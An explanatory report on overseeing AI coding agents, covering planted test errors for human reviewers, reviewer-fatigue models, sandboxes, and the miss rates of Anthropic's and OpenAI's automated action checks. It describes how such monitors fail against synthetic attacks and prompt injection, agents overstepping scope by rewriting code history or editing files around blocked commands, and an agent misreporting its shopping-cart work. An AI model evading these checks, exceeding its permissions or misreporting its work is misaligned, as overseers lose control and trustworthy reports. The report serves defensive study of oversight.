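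These calculations assume that the errors are equally hard to spot in both periods, and the phishing results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. A large airport can work out how difficult each image is from how often screeners miss it over a year. A small team can't, but it can write all its planted errors in advance and draw from them at random in every period, so that one period's set is harder than another's only by chance.

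### Planting errors in an agent's permission prompts

The most obvious giveaway is a command that has nothing to do with the task. If an agent fixing a typo on a web page asks to delete a payroll database, the reviewer may refuse because the request is absurd, which doesn't show that they would notice a plausible error. Real incidents and the findings of deep audits are better models for planted errors. Before using the planted errors, the team can mix them with genuine prompts and ask a colleague to pick out the fakes. If the colleague does much better than chance, the planted errors need rewriting.

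Reviewers may also learn to spot the kinds of error that are planted without getting better at spotting others. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows how to check for this, although the reviewer in that case was software. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened its automated reviewer against the ones it missed. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the new attacks that the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. An organisation that tests people can run a similar check by giving no feedback on some kinds of planted error and seeing whether reviewers get better at catching those too.

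Reviewers will catch a smaller share of attacks designed to defeat them than of ordinary mistakes. The check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, and Anthropic warns that this is not the check's miss rate in normal use. Reports should separate results for red-team items from results for realistic everyday errors, because an average of the two would not show the catch rate for either.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for overseers of AI agents, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Reviewers could raise their scores by refusing more of everything, as they could under audits that penalise only misses, so the organisation should also track how often they refuse ordinary prompts.

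Small samples also make individual scores unfair. At one planted error a week, a reviewer sees 13 in a quarter. In a team of six equally good reviewers who each catch 60% on average, there is a 46% chance that at least one will catch five or fewer. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would often be punishing someone for bad luck. It is fairer to tell everyone about the programme in advance, report results for the whole team, and treat an individual's miss as a reason to offer a break or an explanation.

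Above all, approving a test must not run anything. Changing only the displayed text, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, is safer than sending a real command and relying on another system to block it. But on a live project, the altered text hides a genuine command that the reviewer hasn't seen. Approving the test must not run that command either.

A reasonable protocol for permission prompts would be:

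1. Someone outside the team writes the planted errors, and a second person confirms that they would be harmless even if a reviewer copied one and ran it by hand. For example, they can refer to files and servers that don't exist.
2. The software picks a genuine prompt at random, pauses the agent and displays the planted text in place of the real request. Both buttons only record an answer.
3. As soon as the reviewer answers, the screen says that this was a test and explains in a sentence or two what was dangerous about the request. It then shows the genuine prompt for a separate decision.
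4. The system records the answer, how long it took and how many prompts came before it. It plants at most one error per session, because the reveal will make the reviewer unusually alert for a while.
5. The log labels the answer as a test, so that nobody later mistakes it for a real approval or uses it to train the agent.
6. If any part of the test system fails, the agent stays paused.

The team should first run the whole procedure on a copy of its systems, with someone deliberately approving every planted error.

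It is unclear whether any company that develops or uses AI agents continuously tests its reviewers this way. Anthropic's experiment was a one-off study, and Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors but give no data. The most useful results a continuous programme could publish are the catch rate and false-alarm rate for the same group of reviewers over at least a year, with separate figures for kinds of error on which they never received feedback.

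## Is it better to ask people to review less?

Breaks, audits and planted errors are meant to make people review better. Another approach is to give them less to review, on the grounds that attention is limited and every routine prompt uses some of it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the rest, so warnings alone seem unlikely to help.

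People also cut back on review without anyone deciding that they should. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about almost abandoning review under delivery pressure. An organisation that reduces review deliberately can at least choose which actions go unreviewed.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard, meaning software that gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. The guard sends actions above a chosen score to a person and lets the others run. The reviewer's reliability, or chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

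r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The share stopped then falls to 60% by the 45th review and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

If the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer stops reading them. Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the guard sends everything.

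Turan assumed the decline in reliability and did not measure it, so the result holds only if reviewers tire in this way. The 125 actions are also a small, deliberately difficult set that one author labelled. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the most relaxed called 87 of the actions safe and the most cautious only 45. Two-thirds of the set is dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, so 64% is not a suitable target.

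The benefit also depends on how well the guard chooses. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 5 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the queue, and the reviewer can review 25.

| What the person reviews | Dangerous actions reviewed | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 25 chosen at random | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 chosen by a good guard | 4 | 4 |

Under these assumptions, reviewing a quarter of the actions is better than reviewing all of them only if that quarter contains more than 56% of the danger. If the guard is no better than chance, it is better to have a tired reviewer who sees everything.

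Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If that is how people perform when fresh, a lighter load would at best keep them at about 17%, unless it also made them read each prompt more carefully. That is plausible but untested with agents. Hospitals that removed needless alarms have had mixed results.

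A heavy review load could also help an attacker, who can hide a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sends 26%, the attack only starts to succeed after about 100 harmless actions.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest way to save a reviewer's attention is to make dangerous actions impossible. One way to do this is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections it can use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

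A sandbox doesn't get tired as a reviewer does, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that tasks needing the network or the host computer break the isolation. Users who find the limits frustrating may loosen them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends narrower exceptions, such as one for a particular test command.

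Many safety rules can't be turned into access limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. A classifier estimated that the tool's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labelling suggested that this estimate was too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which the controls do not inspect.

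Limiting what an agent can access is the best protection against dangers that nobody recognises in time. Willison accepts that automated checks are better than constantly asking people for approval, but would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Reserving people for irreversible actions

Reid and colleagues recommend tiered review, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. They also recommend capping each reviewer's load. If the queue exceeds that cap, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

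Tiering raises the share of dangerous prompts in the reviewer's queue. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and a rule selects 20 prompts that include 2 of the 3. The share rises from 0.3% to 10%. Under signal detection theory, a reviewer who has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm would stop 1.7 dangerous actions on average, instead of 0.7. The reviewer would wrongly refuse about 3 harmless actions either way, but would read 20 prompts instead of 1,000. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the harmless prompts in a high-risk queue tend to look more suspicious than average.

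Some companies already do this informally. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses Anthropic's automated check for most work but verifies each action by hand when an agent touches live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health still require approval for messages that an agent sends to other people. These examples come from a vendor's customer stories and are not evidence that the practice reduces harm.

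The difficult part is deciding when an action no longer needs human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, so an agent with a good record of restarting services would still need approval to delete branches of code. It cites a practitioner's suggested threshold of about 95% of actions approved without changes, but no measurements support that figure. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, probably without reading many of them, so an agent could easily pass the threshold because its reviewers were inattentive. A better rule would require evidence that the approved actions were harmless, for example from deep audits or a low rate of reversals.

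### Reviewing plans and finished work

A person can also make one decision about a whole plan or a batch of completed actions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands, so they seem to engage with the plans. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) cites a study in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

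Their own experiments concern finished work by Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two. The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

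That sample is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But misplaced confidence rose, which is a reason not to judge a review screen by its speed or by how much people like it. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a plan makes the process especially prominent. Reviewing in batches also comes too late for anything that cannot be undone.

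### Leaving routine checks to software

Anthropic's auto mode combines several of these approaches. It lets the agent read information, and edit files inside the project, without further checks. A language model classifier checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of agents overstepping. A slower second stage, which rechecked the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In these misses, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite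 the code's history.

The main published miss rates vary enormously with the test:

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Auto mode, April 2026 or earlier | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 10% |
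| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The improvement from 12% to 7% was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had studied while strengthening the check, so it probably overstates the gain against new ones.

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that the classifier did not check. The agent sometimes edited a file directly when the usual command was unavailable, with much the same effect. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

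The result shows a gap in coverage that tests of dangerous commands would not reveal. It doesn't mean that auto mode misses 81% of danger in ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult and Anthropic has changed the check since. Nobody has reported how human reviewers would do on the same tasks, so the result also doesn't show that people are better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

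This comparison has a serious selection problem because it covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produces 6 harmful sessions, but the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both had the same number of harmful sessions. Users also choose their mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic would need to compare similar tasks and count harm across all sessions.

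OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, uses a second agent to judge requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot from OpenAI's staff, it approved 713 of 720 requests and refused the other 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only 3 cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and warn that it can't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

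In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against auto mode. The test also covered an OpenAI model, against which 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review, down from 19.03% with no restrictions. But even with the checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so auto mode's result is mostly due to the models themselves. The test's designers had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and OpenAI later updated its check. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger got a working attack past auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the response he received identified isolation and network controls as the real boundary.

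Both products limit how long an agent can keep trying. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, while Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's fallback brings a person into the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong. But that person may not have followed the work, and the fallback never happens if the check doesn't detect the danger.

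### Amazon's case against relying on approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares this decline to alarm fatigue among emergency nurses. Amazon instead combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a cap on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and whoever deployed it remains responsible for what it does.

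Brandwine's account of human attention fits the evidence from Anthropic's testers, but it is a reason to stop relying on repeated approval, not to remove people altogether. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself, after a series of outages, added extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's account because a senior engineer examining a proposed change has more context and fewer decisions to make than someone answering prompts all day.

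Critics of automated checks can reply that people will become complacent about the check instead of the agent. One Nuro engineer described to Vorwerck running three or four sessions at once and looking in when needed. This need not make people worse off. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so users who rely on the check could run nearly eight times as many actions before the same number of dangerous ones got through. At the miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured, that margin would almost disappear.

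The check may also share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model closely related to the agents it judged, and OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. The classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions attempted by Claude, but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. Shared blind spots could explain that gap, but so could the different kinds of danger in the two sets. A fairer test would give the same actions from several agents to checks built on different companies' models, and measure whether each check misses more mistakes by agents built on related models.

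It is harder to decide who should be responsible. IBM warns that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a nominal reviewer takes the blame. Amazon's rule avoids this by making the person who deployed the agent responsible. But that person may not have written the check, may not be able to inspect how it works, and may have had no warning before it failed. Holding deployers responsible is fairer if they can restrict the agent's access and see how often the check misses danger.

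Someone must also maintain the check. By default, auto mode treats only the code repository in use as safe, so an organisation has to specify which of its other servers and services are safe. These settings go out of date, and a new model may reach the same result in ways the check doesn't cover. The organisation should therefore plant dangerous actions in the check's queue too, and repeat the test whenever the agent, the check or the settings change.

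### Making reviewers slow down

For the decisions that people still make, designers can add a forcing device, a step that makes reviewers think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Most had help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group recorded a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request.

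Together, these devices reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction could reject the one that works best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

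In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people think critically about AI-generated plans for writing tasks, with 214 participants. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort, though participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed. Asking both questions worked no better than asking only about assumptions, so adding friction does not necessarily make people think more.

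Forcing devices don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For agents, making a command's effects easy to verify may therefore matter as much as making the reviewer pause.

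A reviewer can't easily judge a command before seeing it, but could write down beforehand which files or services the next step should affect. The software would then highlight anything else the command would affect. If this took 30 seconds per prompt, it would add 50 minutes over 100 prompts, and people would soon look for a way to turn it off. Doing it only for the five riskiest prompts would add two and a half minutes.

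People in the experiments by Buçinca and Ghosh did only a short series of tasks, so the results cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Reviewers might learn to type the same list every time. An organisation could test this by randomly assigning the extra step to half of its high-risk prompts, then comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with and without it, in the first month and again after six months.
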